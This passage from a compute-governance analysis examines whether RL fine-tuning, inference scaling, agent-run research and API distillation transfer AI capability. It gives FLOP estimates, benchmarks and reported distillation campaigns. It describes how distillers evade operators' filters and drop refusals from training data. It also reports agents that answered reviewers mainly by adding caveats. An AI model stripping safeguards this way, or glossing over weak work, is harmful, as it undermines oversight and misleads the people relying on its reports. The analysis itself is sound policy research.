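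Whether a treaty counts operations or chips therefore matters a great deal for RL. Beam's pretraining took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and its RL run generated over 100 million attempts. If the attempts averaged 20,000 tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 11% of the pretraining FLOP. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, it gives 56%. Both lengths are guesses, and the rule leaves out the extra compute that long texts require. But under a treaty that counted FLOP, the RL run could easily count as a smaller job than pretraining, even though it used more than twice as many chip-days.

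### Generation in one country, training in another

In RL, training on the model's attempts needs the same tightly linked chips as pretraining, while generating the attempts is as easy to divide as other inference. *ReFlow* (2026), a system for making RL more efficient, describes a growing practice of running both steps at the same time on separate groups of chips. One group trains on attempts from a slightly older version of the model while the other generates new attempts.

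The groups can be far apart. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training job with AI chips in three regions. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, handled the generation in clusters across the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage. Each generating cluster then downloaded them and rebuilt the model, so it needed no direct connection to the training cluster. The full model has just over a trillion parameters, but each upload compressed to a few gigabytes because most weights barely change in one step.

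The generating half of such a run looks a lot like a chatbot service. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another openly documented model, describes its generating chips as standard servers that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, plus a command for loading new weights. A provider that hosts only these servers supplies inference, even though the customer is training a model. (How a provider might notice the difference is a later question.)

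This changes the argument over the H20, because the chip is good at inference and so suits the generation step of RL, which takes most of the chip time. A company could update the model on its scarce training chips at home and rent chips abroad to generate the outputs it learns from. The rented chips would technically be running inference, but the customer would still get a better model.

A single project can also contain several RL runs. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to reproduce their behaviour. Reflection combined its experts in a similar way. Neither method requires the experts to train in the same place, so the largest single lease may be a poor guide to the project's size.

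### What the extra training buys

Composer, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, offers the clearest before-and-after comparison at large scale, because Kimi K2.5 can be tested on its own. Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining, mostly on code, then ran RL on tasks that imitate real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a second round of training from the same Kimi checkpoint, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

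| Benchmark (score in %) | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, earlier version | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench, harder version | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (Moonshot's own figure: 73.0) | 73.7 | 79.8 |

CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, which are close to what the model trained on, so the 25-point gain there is impressive but partly reflects that similarity. The gain is still 14 points on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 beats Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's test set-up but by only 0.7 points against the score that Moonshot reported. Cursor calls the two models' performance on this test similar. Measured against Moonshot's score, extra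 training that used perhaps three times the base model's compute added almost nothing on one of the most widely used coding tests, though Composer 2.5 later added six points.

The training was also narrow. According to The Decoder, a Cursor co-founder told Bloomberg that Composer 2 couldn't help with taxes or write poems. The approach worked for coding, and not only on Cursor's own tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on the coding-agent index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

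Small jobs can also produce large gains. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied RL to a model with 4 billion parameters, using 12,000 maths problems. After a first round on the single problems, the researchers combined the same problems into harder compound ones and continued training. This second round raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for strong American school students, by 9.7 points. After a further round, the model reached 37.9%, ahead of three RL-trained models built on an 8-billion-parameter base, which scored between 24.6% and 34.6%. A million attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model, at 8,000 tokens each, would take about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The 758-chip lease could supply nearly 9,000 times that amount at training utilisation.

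*Budget Internalization* (2026) shows that such gains can depend on how many tokens the model is allowed per attempt. The paper trained another 4-billion-parameter model by RL with an allowance of 8,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained model beat the original by 41.3 points with the same allowance, but scored 22.3 points below it when both were allowed 64,000. It had learned to treat 8,000 tokens as a hard limit and gained little from a larger allowance, whereas the original kept improving. Training on easier problems did less of this damage. This fine-tuning therefore made the model cheaper to run, but less capable for a customer willing to pay for long answers.

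Researchers disagree about whether RL mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach occasionally, or brings new problems within reach. If the first view is right, a customer with plenty of chips could get similar results from the original model by sampling many answers and keeping the best, provided the customer can tell which answer is best. One test is to give the model several tries at each problem and count only its best, since making familiar solutions more likely should do little to raise that score. Cursor reports that this score rose along with the average during Composer 2's training, which favours the second view, at least for a large run on varied tasks. The 4-billion-parameter result fits the first view better.

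The base model matters on either view. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the highest score RL could reach tended to rise with the number of pretraining tokens, and that the best share of compute for RL grows with total compute. The first result comes from models with only 20 million parameters, so it may not carry over to models thousands of times larger. Reflection's experience with Beam is at least consistent with the second, since Beam's scores kept rising with RL compute, with "no sign of a plateau".

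### Who leaves with the weights

If an API operator's fine-tuning service keeps the weights, the customer loses the fine-tuned model if the operator closes the account. The customer can still have nearly as much control over the training as on rented chips. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that try to speed up training and inference systems, uses the Tinker API for its training tasks. A program on an ordinary processor chooses the data, computes the rewards and sets the order of updates, while a separate service with AI chips runs the model and changes its weights. Someone with no AI chips could direct a reinforcement learning run this way.

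How much it matters that the operator keeps the weights depends on how hard the job would be to repeat. If the base model is open and the job took four hours, the customer can do it again elsewhere with the same data. It also keeps the tasks and the grading code, which are often the hard part. Reflection found tasks from outside vendors good but expensive, and built its own system to produce enough of them. The customer may also have a record of the attempts. Developers normally throw these away once the weights have changed, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) investigates them as a second store of what RL has taught the model. If they work as one, a customer who saves the attempts keeps part of the gain without ever holding the weights. (Training on the outputs of another company's model is a separate matter.)

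Few customers could repeat a job as large as Beam's (294,000 chip-days) after losing access, so an operator that keeps the weights retains most of the value.

An operator may offer fine-tuning of a closed model that is better than any the customer could download. The customer may then get more capability from the service than from its own fine-tuned copy of an open model, but only while the account lasts, because it can't rebuild the fine-tuned closed model anywhere else.

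Renting chips is usually the larger transfer, because the customer keeps the gain after the contract ends and can alter the model again. But the form of the service doesn't reliably show who holds the weights. Moonshot, quoted by Willison (2026), described Cursor's arrangement as access through Fireworks' "hosted RL and inference platform". Cursor's own training job nevertheless produced each new set of weights and sent the changes to Fireworks, so Cursor had the weights throughout. A notice would therefore have to state whether the customer can take the weights away.

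### Like pretraining, or like inference?

The case for treating fine-tuning like pretraining rests on the model the customer ends up with. A customer who uses the 758-chip lease for RL on a strong open model, instead of for pretraining, may get a model that beats every free alternative in a field the customer cares about. The lease provides 1.6 million chip-hours, nearly a thousand times what the Cantonese project used for its main RL stage and roughly a tenth of Beam's RL run, adjusting for Beam's faster chips. For a lease of this size, fine-tuning could well transfer more capability than pretraining. A rule that covered only new models would also miss work like Cursor's, where the additional training used more compute than the original training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model among the ways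 to reach frontier capabilities below a training-compute threshold. How laws count the original model's compute is a separate problem, but a duty that exempted fine-tuning by name would leave this route open.

The main argument for treating fine-tuning on rented compute like inference is that an ordinary job adds little capability. A customer who adapts an open model on a few million tokens adds very little to what anyone can download, because most of the model's ability came from pretraining, and the customer could do the same work at home in hours. In an RL job, most of the chips may be running inference anyway, and if an operator keeps the weights, the customer still calls a model over a network. The gain may also be narrow or, as with the 8,000-token limit, come at the expense of something else. These arguments apply much less to a run like Beam's, but such runs are rare. *RLPE* (2026),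 which taught a small model to write better prompts for other models, used five rented B200s for 9 to 14 hours per training run, and only two of the five did the training. If every job like that required a notice between governments, officials would have to find runs like Beam's among thousands of reports of minor jobs.

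## When does inference build capability instead of only using it?

Most of the chips in an RL run may do only inference, yet the customer ends up with a better model. Outside RL, a customer can also add capability by using more inference on each question, generating training data for a later model, or running AI agents that do research and engineering. These uses differ in what they leave the customer with when the lease ends.

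### More computation per question

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they usually do better with room to write more. An operator can also have a model attempt the same question many times. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make it almost certain. If the chance per attempt is zero, no number of attempts helps. The operator also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

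The simplest method is to have the model answer each problem many times and take the most common answer. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that R1-Zero, an early version of the model, scored 71.0% on average on the AIME 2024 competition with one attempt per problem, and 86.7% with the majority answer from 64 attempts. Using 64 times as much inference raised the score by about 16 points with the same weights. Voting only works on problems where the right answer is already the model's most common one.

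Proofs that a computer can check avoid this difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that software could verify every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

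The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Counting the cheapest solution to each conjecture gives a rough curve of results against spending:

| Spending allowed on one attempt | Conjectures solved at least once |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 |
| $200 | 2 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $400 | 3 |
| $500 | 4 |
| $700 | 5 |

The curve slightly overstates what larger budgets achieve, because Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. The $405 solution to one conjecture was also accidental. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered it at an older model's rates, which let attempts in the main run reach about $550. They left the $405 solution out of the official score.

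The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Extra inference helped where Astra was already close to a solution, but most of the extra spending produced no solutions. The researchers tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and Astra solved none of them. If all 56 had the same chance of success per attempt, that chance would probably be below 2%.

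These results may understate Astra's mathematical ability, since it had to find each argument and also translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Progress on the conjectures has also been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. We can't tell from the count alone how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

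A customer who rents chips to use more compute on each question keeps the answers, which can be valuable. Bloom, for example, considered each of these conjectures worth a paper in a high-level journal. But the model does not improve, and the next hard question takes as much compute as the last.

### Training data from a developer's own model

A developer can make such gains last by training on the answers. It collects a large set of problems, runs its model several times on each, discards the attempts that fail a check, and trains the next model on the rest. Unlike in RL, where each batch of attempts changes the weights of the model that produced it, the developer stores these attempts in a file and can use them months later, in another country, to train a different model.

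A model can learn from its own output when that output is checked, because the check adds information, as it does in reinforcement learning. The developer can also use a lot of inference to produce each answer, then train the next model to reach the same answer with much less.

DeepSeek used inference to generate training data for R1. It first trained a model with RL until it reasoned well. It then had that model write several solutions to each problem and kept about 600,000 that were correct, readable and in a single language. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, some of them from an earlier model's training set. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on all 800,000 examples, going through them twice, and followed this with more RL. It also used the examples to train six smaller open models.

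The 758 leased chips could generate a set like this in about ten hours with a 70-billion-parameter model. This assumes that each of the 600,000 solutions took four attempts of 8,000 tokens, for a total of 19 billion tokens. In 90 days the chips could generate around two hundred such sets. The solutions worth keeping from one set would come to about 20 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick.

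The training that follows takes little compute. DeepSeek's base model activates 37 billion parameters per token, so two passes over 4.8 billion tokens take about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, half as much as the four-hour fine-tuning run in the worked example. A company with a few hundred suitable chips at home could do it in an afternoon or two. The foreign provider would have supplied only inference, and its machines would hold no new weights for anyone to find.

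Using inference to produce training data works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. For legal advice or research strategy, a developer has to rely on people or another model to judge the attempts, and if they are too lenient, many mistakes end up in the training data.

### Agents as researchers

Inference can also improve models when AI agents work for the developer by writing training code, running experiments and looking for faults in the results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much of its own research and development its Claude models now do.

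In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as AI finding a problem, working out what to do, and then building, testing and deploying the solution.

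Anthropic derived these figures from its own Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. There is little to compare the figures with because public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out. The share of work that agents lead also doesn't measure their share of the progress, since they could lead thousands of routine jobs while people made the few decisions that mattered most.

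It is more useful to ask how much AI speeds up research. In August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, again found no sustained twofold acceleration. An earlier outside analysis, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubted that a previous model had made staff four times as productive. It guessed, with low confidence, that the model's effect was like having everyone work about 1.55 times as fast.

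METR, an independent evaluator, has since reached a somewhat higher estimate with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly to AI helping researchers. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which puts METR closer to Anthropic's position than the doubling suggests. The two organisations also measured slightly different things, and METR's range is wide enough to include a clear twofold effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible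 that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Nobody outside Anthropic can properly check whether its inference is building capability. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

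Agents do much worse when they have to run a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments on AI chips, and free use of the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a submission, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

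The agents did all the engineering without human help but showed poor judgement. Both proposed sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised the drafts through dozens of rounds and never accepted one, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same result.

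More rented chips would not have saved these projects, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. On the Erdős conjectures, by contrast, all of Astra's failed attempts in the main run ended because the money ran out. An agent can keep working towards a proof that passes a proof checker for as long as its budget lasts, but there is no comparable check for a paper's importance. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster, and all of these experiments used an automatic score. Agents have also become good at repeating research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2024 AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in one benchmark of published papers, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered it.

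Two projects is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Anthropic's researchers also had newer models by August, and they supervise their agents, whereas the agents in the experiment had to decide for themselves when an idea had failed. So the evidence from Anthropic is fairly consistent with the evidence from Kirgis and colleagues. Rented agents can speed up a team that already knows which experiments are worth running, but they would do much less for a customer that has chips and no such team.

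### Ten thousand agents on 758 chips

At 10% utilisation, the 758 H100s in the worked example process about 540,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. If an agent uses 50 tokens per second, then

$$\frac{540{,}000}{50} \approx 10{,}800,$$

so the lease could keep some 10,000 agents running at once. Each would run for 2,160 hours over the 90 days, a little more than a full-time working year.

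The number of agents the chips could serve depends heavily on the assumed token rate and utilisation. Fifty tokens per second is a round figure for a model that writes without stopping. Agents often wait for a test or a download to finish, and one that waits half the time needs only half as many tokens, so the same chips could serve twice as many agents. If utilisation were 5% instead of 10%, they could serve half as many.

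Memory may reduce the number of agents further. While an agent works, the chips store a record of everything it has read and written so far. In a common design for a 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers and eight sets of stored values per layer, this record takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or 33 gigabytes for an agent with 100,000 tokens of history. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 15 such agents. The whole lease would then support about 1,400 agents. To run 10,000, the operator would have to keep each agent's history to around 14,000 tokens, which is short for a long programming job. Newer models store their histories much more compactly, and operators can move the histories of waiting agents to cheaper memory, so the true number could be anywhere from 1,400 to more than 10,000.

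The calculation also leaves out experiments. Agents that do AI research need chips to train and test models, and chips used for this can't generate tokens at the same time. If generating tokens for 10,000 agents took all the chips, none would be left to run the training code the agents write.

The calculation also doesn't account for quality, so it doesn't show that 758 chips can do the work of a third of Anthropic's 30,000 agents. Anthropic's agents run on its own models, which are probably much larger than 70 billion parameters, and work alongside people who know how to use the results. The lease buys a lot of labour, but its value is uncertain. It could be very valuable for routine software work, where tests catch most mistakes.

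### Does training compute still determine capability?

Ansari argues that the claim "training compute determines capability" has become "empirically false at the frontier" because models can gain ability from extra inference, agent software can turn a modest model into a powerful system, and developers can compress strong models until they run on consumer hardware. He suggests that a capability that once required $10^{26}$ FLOP of training might need only $10^{24}$ if the developer makes up the difference with repeated sampling and longer reasoning.

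Recent trends give this some support. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which use more inference per question, but also with developers' growing use of RL, which is training. The timing therefore doesn't show how much inference contributed. METR's finding also doesn't show that training compute has stopped mattering, because training compute kept growing throughout.

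The best reply to Ansari is that inference draws out what training has put in. On the Erdős conjectures, five models had the same budget and the same tools, and only the newest solved anything. Even with far more money, it made no headway on most of the rest. A customer can't make up for a weak model with inference if the model's chance of success is close to zero. (Astra may owe its lead to better methods or data as much as to more training compute, so the comparison shows that the trained model matters without showing why.)

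Counting training compute also has a practical defence. An earlier paper, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), sets out the usual case for regulating compute: large training runs are easy to detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. A rough measure may be better than an accurate one that officials can't apply. Ansari largely accepts this. He would keep training thresholds as a first filter for models that might be dangerous, but objects to relying on them alone. This position is more modest and more convincing than his opening claim.

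How far inference can replace training depends on how many questions the customer has. Suppose that a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP can match one trained with $10^{26}$ by making 1,000 attempts at each question where the larger model makes one, at 1,000 tokens per attempt. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the smaller model has about 91 billion parameters and the larger one 910 billion. The smaller model then uses about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per question, a hundred times as much as the larger one. The customer has saved $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on training, and extra inference uses up this saving after

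$$\frac{9.9 \times 10^{25}}{1.8 \times 10^{17}} \approx 550 \text{ million questions}.$$

A popular chatbot would quickly pass that number, so its operator would do better to train the larger model. A weapons laboratory or a team looking for software vulnerabilities might have only a few thousand questions that matter. The 758-chip lease could answer about three million questions this way in 90 days, if the customer could pick out the right answer from a thousand attempts at each.

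## Does API access transfer capability through distillation?

A developer can also use distillation, which means sending requests to someone else's strong model, the teacher, and training its own model, the student, on the answers. If the API operator closes the developer's account, the developer loses access to the teacher but keeps any student it has already trained.

Distillation is common and mostly uncontroversial. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions developers that distil their own models into smaller versions, and OpenAI tools that let business customers distil its models. The dispute is about companies that distil a model without its developer's permission, though permission makes no difference to what the student model learns.

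### From prompts to a trained student

A developer that wants its model to get better at repairing software might start with 100,000 real bugs from public code as prompts. The best prompts are bugs the teacher can fix and the student can't, because the student learns little from problems it already handles. The developer sends the bugs to the teacher's API and stores the repaired code, the explanation and any commands the teacher ran. It then runs every repair against the program's tests and deletes failures and duplicates. The student trains on the remaining repairs, perhaps 60,000, as in full fine-tuning. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which works better on a student that already solves some of the problems.

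A customer can also use the teacher to clean training data or, as CNAS describes, to grade the student's attempts during RL. A grade can be a single number, so the customer may gain a lot from very short answers, although the teacher must still process each attempt.

### Probabilities and text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (often 100,000 or more) a probability of coming next, then picks one. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can record the whole list and train the student to match it, usually by minimising

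$$L_{\text{full}} = \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $v$. The sum reaches zero only when the two lists agree. Most API customers see only the token $y$ that the teacher picked, or at best the probabilities of a few leading candidates. Their student minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_S(y).$$

If the teacher picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ over many picks equals $L_{\text{full}}$ plus a constant. Both losses therefore train the student towards the same probabilities, but text does so with more noise. If the teacher gives a token a 5% chance, the full list of probabilities includes that figure, but someone with only text would need about 475 answers to the same prompt to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point.

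Text has practical advantages, though. At two bytes per probability, the full probability lists for 32 billion tokens would take 6.4 petabytes, compared with roughly 130 gigabytes for the text. Text also works when the teacher and student split text into tokens differently, which makes their probability lists hard to compare. Withholding the probabilities slows distillation through an API but doesn't prevent it.

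Whether the customer can see the teacher's reasoning usually matters more. The solution to a competition problem may be a three-digit number, while the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens and shows how to reach the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI hide much of their models' reasoning from customers, partly because of this.

### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

The most widely quoted figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, each a request and an answer. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, which it based on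 network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies.

In a memo to a US House committee earlier that month, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, according to a Reuters story in The News. CNAS reports that Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without naming who was behind it.

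The alleged volumes then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and another 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million to Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, in June and July. These come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total.

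Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, at least some of the API calls both served customers and supplied training data.

At the end of September, OpenAI described a smaller campaign. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single actor was behind all the activity. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot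 AI spearheaded a campaign*.

The US government has taken the companies' side. In April 2026 the White House issued a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China. The day before, according to CNAS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about the campaigns, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six companies, five of which Anthropic had also named, and describe distillation as the core of their AI strategy.

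There are two reasons to treat the advisory's lists of models with care. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve US models, including GPT-5, to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and the attempt on Fable that Infobae describes was Zhipu's. Anthropic's report covers selected cases, so it doesn't directly contradict the advisory.

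### Denials and missing evidence

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Z.ai did not immediately respond in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. This threat responds to US policy and does not settle whether the companies did what Anthropic and OpenAI allege.

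No court has ruled on the allegations, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later claim, from anonymous sources, that both companies relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. It points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that similar outputs don't prove that one model learned from another. Models can sound alike because they trained on the same web pages, many of which now contain text written by AI.

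The accusers also have an interest in the matter, because they compete with the accused and Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to keep export controls on chips. The government's advisory may rest partly on what the companies told officials, in which case it does not independently confirm their claims.

Still, two companies have described similar activity in some detail, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. CNAS adds that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation of this kind is widespread. Some Chinese laboratories probably collected large numbers of outputs from US models. It is much less certain that their models depend on those outputs, and knowing how many they collected isn't enough to establish that.

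### How much a student learns

DeepSeek ran the clearest public experiment. It fine-tuned smaller open models on its 800,000 examples for R1, and it trained another copy of one of those starting models, with 32 billion parameters, using a long run of reinforcement learning instead.

| Model (score in %) | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
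| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same starting model, RL instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within ten points of its teacher on all three tests and beat the RL-trained model by 7 to 26 points. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training set held 6.4 billion tokens. Training this student on that set once takes about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or a little over an hour on the 758 leased H100s. The smallest student learned from the same examples and did far worse, so a student's size limits how much it can learn.

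DeepSeek distilled R1 under better conditions than an API customer would have, because it could see all of R1's reasoning and choose the best examples. The comparison with RL also leaves out the compute that went into training R1, which a company distilling someone else's model would not have to pay for.

OpenAI has tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning adds to distillation. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes training students from the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what a user sees, which includes final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After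 further training, it stayed ahead only with the most compute tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and the compute was for inference.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The results also suggest that a customer who sees only ordinary output can make up much of the difference with RL. But the experiment compares two kinds of distillation, so it doesn't show how much either student gained over a model not trained on the teacher's output.

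Anthropic reports that distillation brings significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, even with fewer exchanges than the alleged campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. It gave no figures for these claims, so they are hard to compare with DeepSeek's published scores.

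Nobody outside the accused companies can measure what they gained from distillation. CNAS explains that analysts would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests than on abstract puzzles, but CNAS points out that this could result from either distillation or a decision to use scarce chips on commercially useful skills.

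CNAS nevertheless argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to distil at such a scale if it weren't worthwhile. The low price of the data weakens this argument. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens cost $640,000. CNAS says the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company might reasonably buy the data even if it had only a modest chance of helping.

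Some of what makes the teacher useful doesn't carry over. An operator's filters and account checks sit outside the model, so a student can't learn them from the teacher's answers. A student may learn from the teacher to refuse dangerous requests, but the customer can leave refusals out of the training data. The gains may also be narrower than benchmark scores suggest. In a passage summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that distilled products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". A student also falls behind when a better teacher comes out. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

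### One day on 758 chips

Distillation takes very little compute from the API operator. Assume that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account averaged 2,000 tokens each, and that the teacher activates 100 billion parameters per token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the second number is a guess. Then

$$(1.6 \times 10^{7}) \times 2{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{11} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

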